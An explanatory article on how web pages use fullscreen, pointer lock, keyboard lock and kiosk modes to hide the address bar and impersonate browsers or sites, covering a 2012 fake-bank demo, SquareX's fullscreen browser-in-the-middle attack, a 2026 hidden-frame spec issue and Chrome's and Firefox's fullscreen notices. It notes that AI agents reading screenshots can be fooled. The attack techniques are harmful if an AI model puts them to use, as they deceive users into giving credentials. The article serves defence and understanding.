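# How web pages use fullscreen, pointer lock and kiosk modes to hide the browser's own interface, and which defences still protect AI agents

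## Which parts of the screen belong to the browser, and what removes them?

The browser interface is the part of the window drawn by the browser itself, including the address bar, tabs, menus, and back and reload buttons. Developers also call it browser chrome, which is distinct from Google's Chrome browser. The rest of the window belongs to the web page, which can display anything there. Fullscreen, familiar from online video, can hide the interface, as can kiosk mode, while pointer lock and keyboard lock can take over the mouse and keyboard people use to reach it. These features have legitimate uses, but they can also help a dishonest page pass for another site, the browser or the operating system. The deception works on people who look at the screen to find out where they are, and it may also work on AI systems that operate a computer from screenshots.

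A page can copy a bank's logo, layout and wording exactly, but it cannot freely choose its address. Because the browser fetched the page, it can identify the page's origin, which is the scheme (such as HTTPS), host name and port number. Browsers use the origin to decide what a page may do, and Chromium's *Security UX*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes it as the web's fundamental security boundary. People see the origin in the address bar. According to Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, the address is often the only security context that a browser shows directly, and so in many cases the only signal users can reasonably rely on. The same guidelines recommend showing the origin at all times, because users might decide at any moment whether to type a password or believe what they read.

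Only a small part of the browser's interface is reliable evidence of which site is open. *The Line of Death* (2017), an essay on text/plain, the blog of a Microsoft program manager who worked on Internet Explorer and Edge, divides the top of the window into zones. The site chooses the icon and title shown on its tab, as well as everything after the host name in the address, so an attacker can put a payment company's name there. That leaves the domain name, which can mislead even when the browser displays it accurately, because the attacker may have registered one that resembles the company's.

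"The Line of Death", an essay on text/plain, takes its title from the trade's name for the boundary under the address bar. The browser controls only what is above that line, so anything below it is untrustworthy. The address bar counts as evidence only because pages cannot cross the line. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* reports from the project's own research that users understand the boundary poorly and pay more attention to familiar looks and logos than to position. text/plain gives an example from 2007, when a large financial company showed the Internet Explorer team a colour print of a browser window with a picture of a second browser window inside the page. Nobody in the company's information security department had been able to tell that the inner window was fake. The Microsoft host spotted it because the outer window had the look of Windows Vista and the inner one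 that of Windows XP. This is one anecdote about one printout, but people missed the fake even with the real address bar in view. When a page fills the screen, there is no outer window to compare it with.

A fake address bar can do more harm than a fake permission prompt. As Chromium points out, a fake prompt achieves little by itself, because clicking "Allow" on a drawing grants nothing. An address bar's main security purpose is to show which site is open, so a convincing drawing of one can mislead as thoroughly as a real one that is broken.

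Browser makers have already given up the permanent address bar in several places. Chromium lists fullscreen on every platform, installed web apps, and Chrome on Android once the user scrolls down. Fisher (2019) exploited the scrolling case with a demonstration called the inception bar, in which the page draws a false address bar after the real one has slid away. He then accidentally used the fake himself. He concluded that the user's only chance to read the true address was on page load, before any scrolling. He saw no clean fix, because reserving screen space for the browser leaves less for the page.

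### Five modes

**Page fullscreen** begins when a page's script calls the function requestFullscreen() on one element, such as a video player, and the browser stretches that element over the display. It is mostly used for games and video. Mozilla's *Fullscreen API*, a reference for web developers, says this removes all browser interface elements and all other applications from the screen. The browser requires user activation, its record that the user has just clicked, tapped or typed in the page. Content embedded from another site also needs the outer page's permission. Under WHATWG's *Fullscreen API*, the standard maintained by the main browser makers, a script can state whether it would like navigation controls to stay visible. An attacker can therefore ask for them to be hidden, though the browser may follow the user's preference instead. On entry, the browser briefly shows a notice over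 the page saying how to leave. Pressing Escape or F11 ends fullscreen, as does switching to another tab or application.

The user turns on **browser fullscreen** by pressing F11 or picking a command from the browser's menu. The tabs and address bar normally disappear here too. People use it to read or present without clutter.

W3C's *Pointer Lock 2.0* (2026) defines **pointer lock** as a state in which the browser hides the cursor and sends all mouse events to a single element of the page. The reported cursor position stays fixed, and the page receives only the mouse's movements, which the edge of the screen doesn't limit. First-person games need this so that players can keep turning after the cursor would have hit the edge, and 3D modelling software needs it for rotating objects. A page can request pointer lock without fullscreen, which leaves the address bar visible but gives the user no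 cursor to reach it with. The first request needs user activation, but a page that released the lock through its own script can take it again without a new click.

**Keyboard lock** lets a fullscreen page receive keys that the browser or operating system would normally handle. WICG's *Keyboard Lock*, a draft from a group that develops early proposals for web standards, names Escape, Alt+Tab and Ctrl+N among the keys that sites may need. Chrome for Developers' *Capture Keys with the Keyboard Lock API* describes a Linux desktop streamed to a browser tab on a Mac. Without the lock, macOS handles the system shortcuts and the remote machine never receives them. Browser shortcuts can also conflict with game controls. Vandolder (2026), in *Intent to prototype & ship*, the plan for adding the feature to Firefox, gives the example of Ctrl+W, which closes a browser tab but in many games means walking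 forward while crouching.

Two designs of keyboard lock are in use. Chrome has used the WICG version since release 68. Safari 26.4 and Firefox use the WHATWG version, in which the page requests the keys in the same call that requests fullscreen. Firefox added it in version 151 (Mozilla, *Firefox 151 release notes for developers (Stable)*), which was released on 19 May 2026 (Mozilla, *Firefox 151 release notes for enterprise admins*, 2026). WICG aims to let pages capture Alt+Tab where the operating system permits, while WHATWG lists it among the keys too sensitive to lock. Under both specifications, pages cannot capture Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, and a long press of Escape must still let the user exit when a short press no longer does.

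For a time, Chrome also showed a permission prompt for both keyboard lock and pointer lock. Xu (2024), in *PSA*, announced the prompt to Chromium developers as a measure against tech-support scams, and Steiner (2024), in *The Keyboard Lock and the Pointer Lock APIs require permission*, told site owners to expect it from Chrome 131. A games site then reported that players who had once clicked "never allow" could no longer play, and that others saw the prompt every second or so. Xu announced a rollback in December 2024. A month later, the plan was to restore the prompt only for keyboard lock, on the grounds that attackers abuse pointer lock less.

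**Kiosk mode** is the only one of the five that starts before any page has loaded. Whoever launches the browser adds a command-line option, and the browser fills the screen and shows no controls. Mozilla's *Firefox for Enterprise Kiosk mode* lists libraries, vending machines and public transport as places to use it. Firefox hides the menus, toolbar, address bar and tabs, shows no close button when the mouse reaches the top edge, and disables F11 and the right-click menu. text/plain's *Lock down web browsing using Kiosk Mode* (2022) describes much the same behaviour in Edge. Microsoft also uses the name for a "public browsing" setup with several tabs, but that is a restricted browser and not what kiosk mode means here.

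| Mode | Who can start it | What leaves view | What happens to input | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page fullscreen | The page's script, after user activation | Browser interface, other applications | Clicks and ordinary keys reach the page as before | Video, games |
| Browser fullscreen | The user, with F11 or a menu command | Normally the browser interface | No extra capture | Reading, presenting |
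| Pointer lock | The page's script, in or out of fullscreen | The system cursor | All mouse input goes to one element | First-person games, 3D modelling |
| Keyboard lock | The page's script, with effect only in page fullscreen | Nothing further | The page gains browser shortcuts and short presses of Escape | Remote desktops, games |
| Kiosk mode | Whoever launches the browser | All browser controls | The browser ignores F11 and right-click | Public terminals, signage |

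### Page fullscreen and browser fullscreen are different states

The two kinds of fullscreen can look identical on screen, but the browser treats them differently. Chromium developers (2012) distinguish them in a source-code comment as "tab fullscreen" and "browser fullscreen". In tab fullscreen, the page changes its own layout, for example by letting a video fill the tab, so the browser has to notify the page when the user forces an exit. In browser fullscreen, the page has more room but its layout rules don't change.

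A script can end page fullscreen by calling exitFullscreen(). WICG notes that in browser fullscreen, that call does nothing, the page does not receive the usual fullscreen events, and only the shortcut that started fullscreen will end it. Keyboard lock does not apply there either, so an attacker's page cannot capture Escape. The page also cannot start or end browser fullscreen.

Browser fullscreen also carries risks. Mozilla's *Full-screen API Security Review* from October 2011 records a proposal to allow fullscreen only when the user pressed F11 or a toolbar button. The reply was that the vulnerability would remain, and that F11 was in some ways worse because it came with no warning and no limits on typing. Someone browsing in that state can arrive at a hostile page with the address bar already hidden. The two states can also overlap. Chromium's code records whether the window was in browser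 fullscreen before a page requested its own, so leaving page fullscreen can return the user to browser fullscreen, where the address is still hidden.

### What Mozilla's designers expected in 2011

The danger was already known by then. *Scaring people with fullScreen* (Willison, 2008) described a trick using the fullscreen mode of Flash, a browser plug-in for video and animation. A page could hide the "press Esc" message among similar-looking visual noise and then imitate the interface of the entire operating system. Flash limited the damage somewhat by blocking typing in fullscreen.

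Mozilla's first plan for page fullscreen relied on the same limit. Its design page, *Gecko:FullScreenAPI*, proposed two kinds of fullscreen. One switched off letters and digits, and browsers could grant it freely after a click. The other allowed full typing and would need more caution. On 21 April 2011, a contributor who signed as Jesse objected that attackers did not need the keyboard. Some banks asked customers to enter a PIN by clicking a keypad drawn on the screen, to defeat software that records keystrokes, so a fake bank page could collect the PIN through the mouse.

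Other items on Jesse's list needed no input from the user, because the harm would come later or outside the browser. A fake bank page might display the attacker's phone number with a request to call about possible fraud. Fake tweets might report that the reader's company had been sold. The page might also imitate the screen a Mac shows when it needs to be restarted, and Jesse doubted that anyone seeing it would think of pressing Escape before reaching for the power button. More generally, advice on checking which site one is on would have to start with pressing Escape instead of looking at the address bar.

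Robert O'Callahan (roc), who designed the initial model, replied to the restart example that attackers had no reason to do it. He may have been right, since an attacker gains nothing from a restart by itself. But text/plain (2023) describes the phone call example as a common pattern, with a technical-support desk in place of the bank. A fullscreen page displays a warning that the computer is under attack, gives a number to call, and uses pointer lock and keyboard lock to make leaving harder.

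Jesse preferred a fullscreen button on the browser's own toolbar, so that no page could start fullscreen itself. O'Callahan replied that a page may have several elements worth enlarging, and that people look for the control on the video itself. O'Callahan's side won, and according to the October review, Mozilla planned to require a recent user action, show a warning and leave fullscreen when the user typed a letter or digit. That plan restricted typing in fullscreen, whereas Firefox 151 lets a fullscreen page ask for more keys than a page in a window gets.

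Chrome's developers now say it is inherently difficult to tell a fullscreen page from the browser's own interface. In Chromium's *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ*, they rate most reports of fullscreen tricks as minor or as ordinary bugs, because malicious sites succeed without such tricks: the site already controls every pixel, and users struggle to tell whether they are in fullscreen at all. Looking more closely at the screen therefore cannot show whether the page or the browser drew it. Proof of the page's identity has to come from something seen earlier, such as an address the user read before the screen changed; from an action, such as pressing a key that brings back the real address bar; or from outside the page, such as the browser's internal record of the address, which software can read without looking at the screen. An AI agent that works from screenshots and no longer has the earlier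 ones cannot check what address was shown before the change.

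## How does a page fill the screen and imitate a browser?

A page can cover the address bar with one function call and one click. It can then show pictures of a browser or, in a more recent version of the trick, a live view of a real browser running on the attacker's machine. The user's browser checks several things before it lets the page fill the screen, but it doesn't check what the page will display.

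### What the browser checks

WHATWG's standard sets out what the browser does when a script calls requestFullscreen(), and the developers of Servo, an open-source browser engine, have copied its conditions into their source code as comments. Slightly simplified, the browser:

1. refuses the call if the element belongs to a document that is no longer the active one in its tab or frame;
2. checks that the element is of a suitable kind (most HTML elements are, but dialog boxes are not), that it is attached to the document, and that the document has permission to use fullscreen;
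3. checks that no user setting, security risk or limit of the device rules fullscreen out;
4. checks for user activation;
5. uses up that activation if all the conditions hold;
6. enlarges the area in which the page appears to the full dimensions of the screen, and optionally shows a message on how to undo this;
7. checks again that the element is in the same document and still has permission;
8. marks the element as fullscreen, along with any frames that contain it, switches on keyboard lock if the script asked for it, and reports success to the page.

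A film and a picture of a browser window showing a bank's website both pass these checks. The standard's layout rules pin the enlarged element to all four edges of the screen and remove its margins, and the page's own styles cannot override them. A video needs these rules to fill the display, but they also remove any border that would reveal a fake desktop.

The standard's editors warn in their security notes that a site could recreate the browser or even the operating system. They say browsers should make sure users know something is fullscreen, for example with an overlay, and should provide an exit that always works. However, the standard's fullscreen procedure makes the message optional, so a browser can leave it out. Safari was showing no message when researchers complained to Apple in 2025.

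A page embedded in another site also needs that site's permission to go fullscreen. By default, the permission covers only the site's own origin, so if a news site contains frames from a video service and an advertiser, neither can fill the screen. The news site can give a frame permission by adding the attribute "allowfullscreen" to it. If any document in a chain of nested frames lacks the permission, nothing inside that document can fill the screen. A script that tries gets an error, according to MDN's *Element*, part of Mozilla's reference site for web developers.

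This rule stops an advertisement from taking over the screen without the news site's consent. It does not restrict the outer page, which needs no other site's permission, and the attacker controls that page in both attacks described below.

### The required click

The browser's record of user activation holds a time and nothing else. Servo's code includes the definition from the HTML standard, which gives each window a single value. This is the time of the last activation, or positive infinity if the user has never activated the page, or negative infinity if a function call has used the activation up. The window has "transient activation", the kind that fullscreen requires, at time *t* if

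*a* ≤ *t* < *a* + *d*

where *a* is the recorded value and *d* is how long the browser lets an activation last. Both infinities make the condition fail, since no moment comes after positive infinity or before negative infinity. The record does not include which button the user clicked or what its label was. When a script asks for fullscreen, a click on a video's fullscreen button and a click on "Log in" therefore count the same.

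MDN's *Transient activation* lists the actions that count as user activation: pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger from a touchscreen, and pressing most keys. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not count, so a page cannot go fullscreen while someone is only scrolling through it. Escape and the browser's own shortcuts are also excluded. Otherwise, a page could use the key press that ended fullscreen to start it again.

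Activation lasts for a few seconds. *The User Activation API*, an article from WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, explains that the length varies by browser engine and that the page cannot read the timer. Rousso (2022), in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, changed WebKit's timer to five seconds to match other browsers better. This gives a legitimate page time to finish some work, such as processing an image before sharing it, but a malicious page can use it to separate the click from its effect. Someone might dismiss a cookie banner, start reading and see the screen change four seconds later, with no obvious connection to the click.

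Each user activation, such as a click, allows one fullscreen call. WebKit has followed this rule since December 2022, after Caceres (2022), in *Make requestFullscreen() consume user activation*, asked for it to match the engines of Chrome and Firefox. Jägenstedt (2019), the standard's editor, put the step that consumes the activation early in the procedure, so a call that fails a later check can still use up the click. Putting it later would have made it unpredictable which of two simultaneous calls would succeed.

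Opening a new window uses up the activation too. Jägenstedt tested this in May 2024 and found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all refuse to make a new window fullscreen on the same click that opened it. An attacker therefore needs two clicks to open a pop-up and make it fill the screen, but only one to enlarge part of the page that is already open.

The click can land anywhere on the page. Browser makers share a set of automated tests, and the instructions in one of them, Searchfox's *Test for click activation trigger*, are to click anywhere in the document. The test can also run with a click from automation software, so the click does not have to come from a person. A page can listen for clicks across its whole surface, or it can wait for one that the visitor is almost certain to make, such as a click on a cookie banner, a login button or a video's play button.

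text/plain's author, Eric (2020), in *Browser Basics User Gestures*, calls user activation a weak protection, and one that fails in both directions. Sometimes it grants a power that the user did not mean to give, and sometimes it blocks something the user wanted. For fullscreen, it does stop a page from filling the screen the moment it loads. But a person who clicks "Log in" has agreed to log in, and the browser treats that as agreement to lose sight of the address bar.

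### When no click is needed

The standard itself makes one exception, allowing a page to go fullscreen without user activation if the user has just rotated the device. This is useful on phones, where people turn the screen sideways to watch a video.

Chrome Enterprise has a broader exception. Administrators can list trusted origins in the AutomaticFullscreenAllowedForUrls policy, and pages from those origins may then fill the screen without a click. Users can grant the same permission, but only to Isolated Web Apps, which developers package and sign instead of serving like ordinary pages. Since Chrome 128, sites have been able to check whether they have the permission. Google's documentation gives an example of a pop-up window that goes fullscreen as soon as it loads, and the intended uses include shop tills, financial dashboards and medical imaging.

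An ordinary phishing site cannot get this permission by asking its visitors. The danger is that an attacker who managed to run a script on a trusted origin would not have to wait for a click. Google restricted the feature "initially" and wrote that it might become available more widely. Wasserman (2024) proposed that the standard should allow for browsers configured this way, but the condition that Servo's developers copied from the standard mentions only user activation and rotating the device.

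Walker (2021) noted that when an element is already fullscreen, Chrome accepts another fullscreen call on it without requiring or using up a user activation. This gains an attacker little, since the page already fills the screen. Chromium also counts a button press on a game controller as user activation, just as it does a mouse click, and in July 2026 Jesup proposed adding this to the standard.

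### A fake bank in 2012

In October 2012, the programmer Feross Aboukhadijeh showed how little an attacker had to add to a fullscreen call. His demonstration was a web page with a link to Bank of America. When a visitor rested the mouse on the link, the browser displayed the bank's real address, because the link did point there. But a page's script can change what a click does, and the browser's preview of the address doesn't show this.

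When the visitor clicked, the script cancelled the navigation, so the browser stayed on Aboukhadijeh's page and never contacted the bank. The same click provided the user activation needed to request fullscreen for the whole page. Browsers still used different names for the fullscreen function, so the script tried the standard name, then WebKit's and Mozilla's.

The script then revealed pictures of the operating system's menus, a browser window and the bank's website, all of which were already in the page. The fake window showed the bank's address with a green padlock, which at the time meant an encrypted connection. The visitor had clicked a link to the bank and now saw what looked like its website, with the right address above it.

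Aboukhadijeh's page chose pictures that matched the visitor's browser and operating system. The pictures came from screenshots of Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Windows, OS X and Ubuntu, which Aboukhadijeh had cut into pieces so that they could stretch to any screen size. The page loaded them in advance so that they would appear at once. The trick also worked on people already in fullscreen when they clicked. It failed if a visitor opened the link in a new tab, because the script took over only normal clicks.

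The bank's website was also a picture, so nobody could log in to it. Aboukhadijeh pointed out that a real attacker would use a working copy. It could have collected passwords in Chrome and Firefox, which by then allowed typing in fullscreen, but Safari appeared to block it. So the typing restriction Mozilla had planned a year earlier was not protecting Firefox users.

Aboukhadijeh acknowledged that the clock in the fake OS X menu bar would almost certainly be wrong, although a script could correct it. He also said that visitors might notice that their bookmarks or menu bar programs were missing, and that the one-second animation Chrome played on entering fullscreen on OS X might alert experienced users. All of these clues depend on visitors remembering how the screen looked before or knowing how it should look.

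Aboukhadijeh thought most people would miss the changes on screen because of change blindness, the tendency to overlook large changes in a scene. In the post, Aboukhadijeh offered to bet that the attack would catch at least 10% of web users, and probably many more, but that number is a guess. Change blindness is well established, but the experiment cited in the post did not involve browsers, so it cannot show how many people would fall for this fake.

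### A live browser in place of pictures

A picture of a browser stops being convincing when the user does something the attacker has not prepared for, such as opening a menu or a new tab. In May 2025, the security company SquareX described an attack it calls fullscreen browser-in-the-middle, which doesn't have that weakness.

In the ordinary browser-in-the-middle attack, introduced in a 2021 paper from the University of Salento, the attacker runs a real browser on a remote computer and opens a real login page in it. The victim's browser shows a live picture of that remote browser in a pop-up window, using noVNC, a program for viewing a remote desktop inside a web page. Everything the victim types goes to the attacker's machine. Because the site is genuine, the login succeeds, and the attacker's browser is then logged in to the victim's account.

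Security Boulevard's *Safari Vulnerability Enables Attackers to Steal Credentials with Fullscreen BitM Attacks* (2025), a longer version of SquareX's account, notes that the victim's own address bar, in the window behind the pop-up, still shows the malicious site's address. A cautious user may notice it just before entering a password. Fullscreen prevents this by covering the address.

SquareX's *Fullscreen BitM* works through an example with Figma, a web-based design tool. The victim clicks a fake Google advertisement and lands on a copy of Figma's website, which the attacker can host with a large cloud provider whose domains many companies trust by default. When the victim clicks "Log in", the click provides the user activation, and the page enlarges a previously minimised and invisible view of the remote browser. The screen now shows Figma's real login page.

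SquareX's description fits the rules on user activation. One click cannot both open a new window and make it fullscreen, so the attacker has to load the remote view before the victim clicks the login button. The button then only has to make that view fullscreen. SquareX slightly exaggerates when it says that any interaction with the page will do, because scrolling with the mouse wheel does not count, but it is right that browsers do not restrict which button a page can use.

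After logging in, the victim can open more tabs in the remote browser and carry on working while the attacker watches. The tabs and address bar on the screen can therefore belong to a real browser, but it is the attacker's. Its address bar can correctly show Figma's address because the remote browser is visiting Figma, while the victim's own browser is still on the malicious site. Someone who checks the displayed address for a misspelt domain will find no mistake.

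Some of the flaws from 2012 probably remain. A remote browser would not have the victim's bookmarks or extensions unless the attacker had copied them, and it might look different from the victim's usual browser. But its buttons and menus work and pages load, so the victim can no longer expose the fake just by using it.

It is less clear how often criminals use the fullscreen version. SquareX says its researchers have seen multiple instances of attackers using fullscreen to cover the address in this way, but its description of the attack gives no count. SquareX also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that it says can stop these attacks, and it invites companies to request a trial on the page describing the problem. SquareX also argues there that other kinds of security software miss the attack, which may be true but is also a reason to buy its product. The mechanism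 can be understood without relying on SquareX's claims, since it follows from the standard and from the way remote desktops work.

### Why SquareX singled out Safari

The attack works in every major browser. According to SquareX, it is most convincing in Safari because Chrome, Edge and Firefox briefly display a message when a page goes fullscreen, while Safari shows only a swipe animation. SquareX considers the animation barely noticeable and doubts that most users connect it with fullscreen. Aboukhadijeh had already observed in 2012 that Safari played an animation of about half a second and then gave no further indication.

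Apple declined to change it. BleepingComputer's *Apple Safari exposes users to fullscreen browser-in-the-middle attacks* reports that SquareX received a "wontfix" reply, in which Apple explained that the animation was there to indicate the change and should be enough. CPO Magazine's *Fullscreen BitM Attack Discovered by SquareX Exploits Browser Fullscreen APIs* (2025), which reprints SquareX's press release, says Apple had no plan to address the issue. Both accounts of Apple's position come from SquareX. BleepingComputer asked Apple for comment but had not received one by publication.

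Safari was working as Apple had designed it during this attack, though some headlines reported a vulnerability in the browser. CyberInsider's *Apple Safari Users Vulnerable to Stealthy Browser Attacks* describes a design oversight rather than a flaw in the code, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Browser Exploit Technique Undermines Phishing Detection* says the attack relies on legitimate browser behaviour.

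The standard's procedure makes the message optional, which supports Apple. But its security notes say that browsers should ensure users are aware of fullscreen, and an animation does this only if people notice it and know what it means. Chromium's developers also list Chrome's fullscreen animation as a visual cue when they explain why covering up the message is not by itself a vulnerability. But Chrome shows a message as well as the animation, so a user who misses one may still see the other.

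It is unclear how much a message would have helped the victim in the Figma example. SquareX itself calls the messages in other browsers subtle and says most people may not be suspicious of fullscreen even if they see one. Safari users are less likely to notice the change, but nobody in this dispute has measured how much less likely. To avoid the problem earlier, Infosecurity Magazine advises going to a service directly instead of through an advertisement, email or social media post.

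### A frame that disappears after going fullscreen

The attacks so far use fullscreen as its designers intended, but in March 2026 the standard's editors received a report of a gap in the rules themselves. Farre (2026) described a page that places its own content next to a frame from another site. When a video inside the frame goes fullscreen, the outer page hides the frame with the styling instruction "display: none", and its own content becomes visible instead. The user may believe that this content belongs to the framed site.

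Under the standard, the browser leaves fullscreen when a script removes the fullscreen element from the document. The gap arises because a hidden frame is still part of the document, so fullscreen continues even though the element that started it is no longer visible. The second round of checks in the procedure does not help because it happens before the outer page hides anything.

An attacker could put a genuine video from a site the user trusts in the frame, and the user might willingly click its fullscreen button. Firefox's message names the domain that is going fullscreen. If it named the trusted site and the attacker's content then appeared, the browser's own warning would make that content seem to come from the trusted site.

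Farre suggested that the browser should treat a fullscreen element as removed if it, or the part of the page containing it, becomes invisible. Pieters (2026) replied that the rule could use the HTML standard's existing definition of an element "being rendered". The next day, Farre closed the report as completed. By then its title had changed from "Spoof/Attack vector for fullscreen spec" on 10 March to the vaguer "Fullscreen spec issue" on 11 March, according to W3C's mailing-list index (2026). The people involved may have wanted to draw less attention to the problem while browser makers worked on it.

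Mozilla has since released a fix for Firefox. NVD's *CVE-2026-6762* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, cites the same Mozilla bug number as Farre's report. It describes a "spoofing issue" fixed in Firefox 150 and in two long-term support versions, 115.35 and 140.10. Only the bug number links the entry to the report, because the entry does not explain the technique and Mozilla restricts access to the bug itself. In an assessment added to the entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the possible harm as low in each category and notes that the attack needs some action by the user.

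The standard has not changed in the same way. The report is marked as completed, but the current text has no rule about hidden frames. Other browser makers may have dealt with the problem on their own, but neither Farre's report nor the database entry covers Chrome or Safari.

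## What does the fullscreen notice tell the user, and for how long?

After a page fills the screen, most browsers show a short notice over it. Chrome's notice names the site and the key for leaving fullscreen, stays for about four and a half seconds, and doesn't return while the user keeps working. Firefox's notice gives similar information for about three seconds. Neither notice includes a warning that an address bar on the screen may now be a picture, so users have to work that out themselves and remember it after the notice disappears.

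In 2012, Firefox and Chrome both prompted the user to approve fullscreen. Within about four years both had dropped the prompt, because their developers decided it wasn't worth the trouble it caused.

### From a question to a notice

Mozilla's first design, in the October 2011 security review, would dim the page for the first two seconds of fullscreen and show a warning for the first four. Even users who didn't read the warning would see the page darken. The reviewers wanted to add the site's domain or address to the warning. They also noted that blind users would need a warning that didn't depend on sight, but they treated this as a usability issue, not a security one.

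The reviewers also considered relaxing the typing restriction, so that Firefox would repeat the warning instead of leaving fullscreen when the user typed a letter or digit. This became a nuisance in games, because many of them use the W, A, S and D keys for movement, and every press brought the warning back. Pearce (2012), a Mozilla developer, removed the repeated warning and, to keep the change safe, made Firefox require the user to allow or deny fullscreen. This began with Firefox 15, which Mozilla planned to release in August 2012. A page could not get pointer lock until the user had answered. Users could tick a box to make Firefox remember their answer. If they had approved a site this way, Firefox then showed only a notice that disappeared after a few seconds.

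The browser asked the user about fullscreen only after the page had already filled the screen. Pearce (2013) described this as asking forgiveness instead of permission, and explained that it made scripts easier for developers to write. With location requests, the browser asked first, and the user could ignore the request and approve it later from an icon in the address bar. A script waiting for an answer couldn't tell whether the user had ignored the question or was about to approve it, whereas a fullscreen script got its result at once. The reason was developers' convenience rather than safety, and asking late meant that the question appeared on top of whatever the site had chosen to display.

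Users disliked the prompt. One reader of Pearce's announcement found it strange to be asked about fullscreen after a game had already entered it. Another, Lozzy, called the prompt irritating and suggested keeping the brief warning for videos and asking only when a site accepted typed letters and digits. Pearce replied, as Jesse had a year earlier, that attackers did not need users to type. Pearce had also seen a fake virus warning on a relative's computer and thought that fullscreen would make such a warning more convincing. Pearce thought the best defence was for users to be aware of what was happening, and that a prompt forced them to pay attention. Chrome used the same kind of prompt at the time.

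By 2015, YouTube was moving its videos away from Flash, so many more people would soon see Firefox's own fullscreen prompt. In *Redesign content fullscreen experience to be less intrusive and jarring when possible*, benjamin asked for something less invasive. Verdi, the Mozilla designer who took on the work, listed the prompt's problems. It looked alarming for something as ordinary as watching a video, and it blocked the page until the user answered. Anyone who clicked "deny" and let Firefox remember the choice could no longer use fullscreen on that site. People wearing virtual reality headsets couldn't see the prompt, and games that wanted several permissions stacked one dialog on another.

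A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker had suggested several improvements. In one, Firefox would drop the prompt and instead show a thin address bar for the first three seconds and again whenever the user interacted with the page. The contributor was probably Jesse, since they linked to the objections of April 2011 as "my arguments". A person typing a password into a fake bank site would have seen the real address while typing. The bar would have inconvenienced video viewers little, but players would have had to click a "hide" button in every game.

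Verdi's design kept the address in the notice but no longer repeated the notice. Verdi wanted to make it obvious that a page was entering fullscreen. The screen would fade to black and back over one second. Verdi chose a fade partly because it looks different from the animation a Mac plays when a whole application goes fullscreen, and a user who can't tell the two apart is easier to fool with a fake browser. A notice would then slide in from the top, showing the page's address, whether the connection was secure, and a button for leaving fullscreen.

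The notice would last three seconds, including 20 frames to slide in and 20 to slide out. The fade in the same design takes 30 frames and lasts one second. If the notice ran at the same rate, it would stay still for 50 frames, or about 1.7 seconds. A user already looking at it could read a short address in that time.

Mozilla's security advisers had also recommended treating unencrypted pages more strictly, for example with a notice that stayed on the screen. Verdi did not fully adopt this, arguing that it mainly guarded against a page going fullscreen while nobody was there, which can't happen because fullscreen requires a click or key press. But a permanent notice would also have helped people who were there and had forgotten that the page was fullscreen.

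A developer who worked on the change acknowledged in another Mozilla discussion that removing the prompt might look like a loss of security. The developer expected video sites and games to stop depending on browser plugins for fullscreen, and considered that a much bigger improvement. The trade was reasonable in 2015, when plugins such as Flash were a constant source of security holes. Browsers have since dropped Flash, so users now have that benefit, but they still have less protection in fullscreen than they had in 2012.

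Chrome began a similar change the same summer. *Added flag simplified-fullscreen-ui* (Giuca, 2015) created an experimental setting that granted fullscreen and pointer lock without asking the user. A few months later, Giuca's *Enable the simplified-fullscreen-ui flag by default on Aura* turned the setting on for everyone on Windows, Linux and ChromeOS. When the developers made the matching change for phones, they wrote in Chromium's *Android* that they no longer considered it "worthwhile" to make users accept fullscreen manually. In 2016, Giuca's *Delete unused code for exclusive access permission prompting* removed what was left of the prompt on other platforms.

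### How Chrome's notice works

In a comment in the notice's source file, Chromium's developers write that fullscreen is a big security risk because it allows phishing and other fakery (Chromium, 2012). They say the project decided long ago not to ask for confirmation and that this will not change, so the notice is "the only defense that Chromium can provide". The file's copyright line is dated 2012, but the developers have revised the code many times since.

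Because the notice is the only defence, Chrome tries to keep it above everything else. It requests a window layer for the notice that it calls "security surface", which is above its ordinary windows. It centres the notice horizontally, 45 pixels below the top of the screen.

The current settings are the ones that an older revision of the code already used. Chromium sets the display time, kShowTime, to 3.8 seconds, and the quiet period before the notice can return, kSnoozeTime, to 15 minutes. The display time starts when the notice begins to appear, and the fade-in takes the first 0.35 seconds of it. When the time is up, the notice takes another 0.7 seconds to fade out:

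3.8 s + 0.7 s = 4.5 s on screen, of which 3.8 s − 0.35 s = 3.45 s at full strength.

In Chromium's list of messages, the usual text is the site's name followed by "To exit full screen, press Esc". If the page has keyboard lock, the instruction is to press and hold Esc. Pointer lock has its own message with instructions for getting the cursor back. The fullscreen notice can also announce a download, since the browser's usual download controls are hidden.

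Two recent improvements to the notice, both on by default, add the site's name and put an opaque background behind the text (Chromium, 2025). Without the opaque background, the page partly shows through, and its colours and text can make the message harder to read. The name appears without "https://", and Chrome leaves it out if the page has no ordinary origin, as with some frames that a site has deliberately isolated.

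In an attack like the one on Figma users, the site name in the notice matters more than the exit instruction. The address bar of the attacker's remote browser shows Figma's real address, but Chrome's notice must show the name of the site that went fullscreen, which is the attacker's. For a few seconds, two different site names are on the screen, and only the one in the notice comes from the user's own browser. A user who reads both can spot the fake without knowing how the page works. An attacker can make the names look more alike by registering a domain that resembles Figma's, but can't make the notice show Figma's own domain.

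Users can't click the notice, because Chromium's code (2016) stops the operating system from sending it mouse or keyboard input. The only way out shown in the notice is a key to press. The same code marks the notice as an alert for screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud, so Chrome's notice also reaches blind users, whose needs Mozilla's reviewers had raised in 2011.

### A reminder for people who remember

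Chrome shows the notice again only on the first user input after more than 15 minutes without any. In Chromium's code, each input restarts the 15 minutes, so someone who works steadily in a fake browser window for three hours sees the notice only once, at the start. The project's automated tests check that the notice starts disappearing within five seconds, stays away if the user does something right afterwards, and returns on input after 16 idle minutes (Chromium, 2024).

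Chrome makes one exception by showing the notice twice when a page goes fullscreen without any recent interaction from the user, first immediately and then again at the user's first input. This covers pages that have permission to go fullscreen without a click, when nobody may be watching. Someone who clicks "Log in" and looks away doesn't get the second notice, because the click counts as recent interaction.

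In August 2015, Giuca proposed in *Change exclusive access popup behaviour with simplified-fullscreen-ui* to show the notice again after one minute without activity. A reviewer who signed as scheib suggested a comment explaining why the browser should hold back further notices in the meantime: "we have recently shown one and expect the user remembers". The reviewer also thought one minute was much too short, because it would annoy people giving presentations. The developers had earlier discussed periods between ten minutes and an hour, and Giuca settled on an hour. The current quiet period of 15 minutes is shorter, but the reasoning is the same. In an older version of Chromium's code, the stated reason is "to avoid bothering the user".

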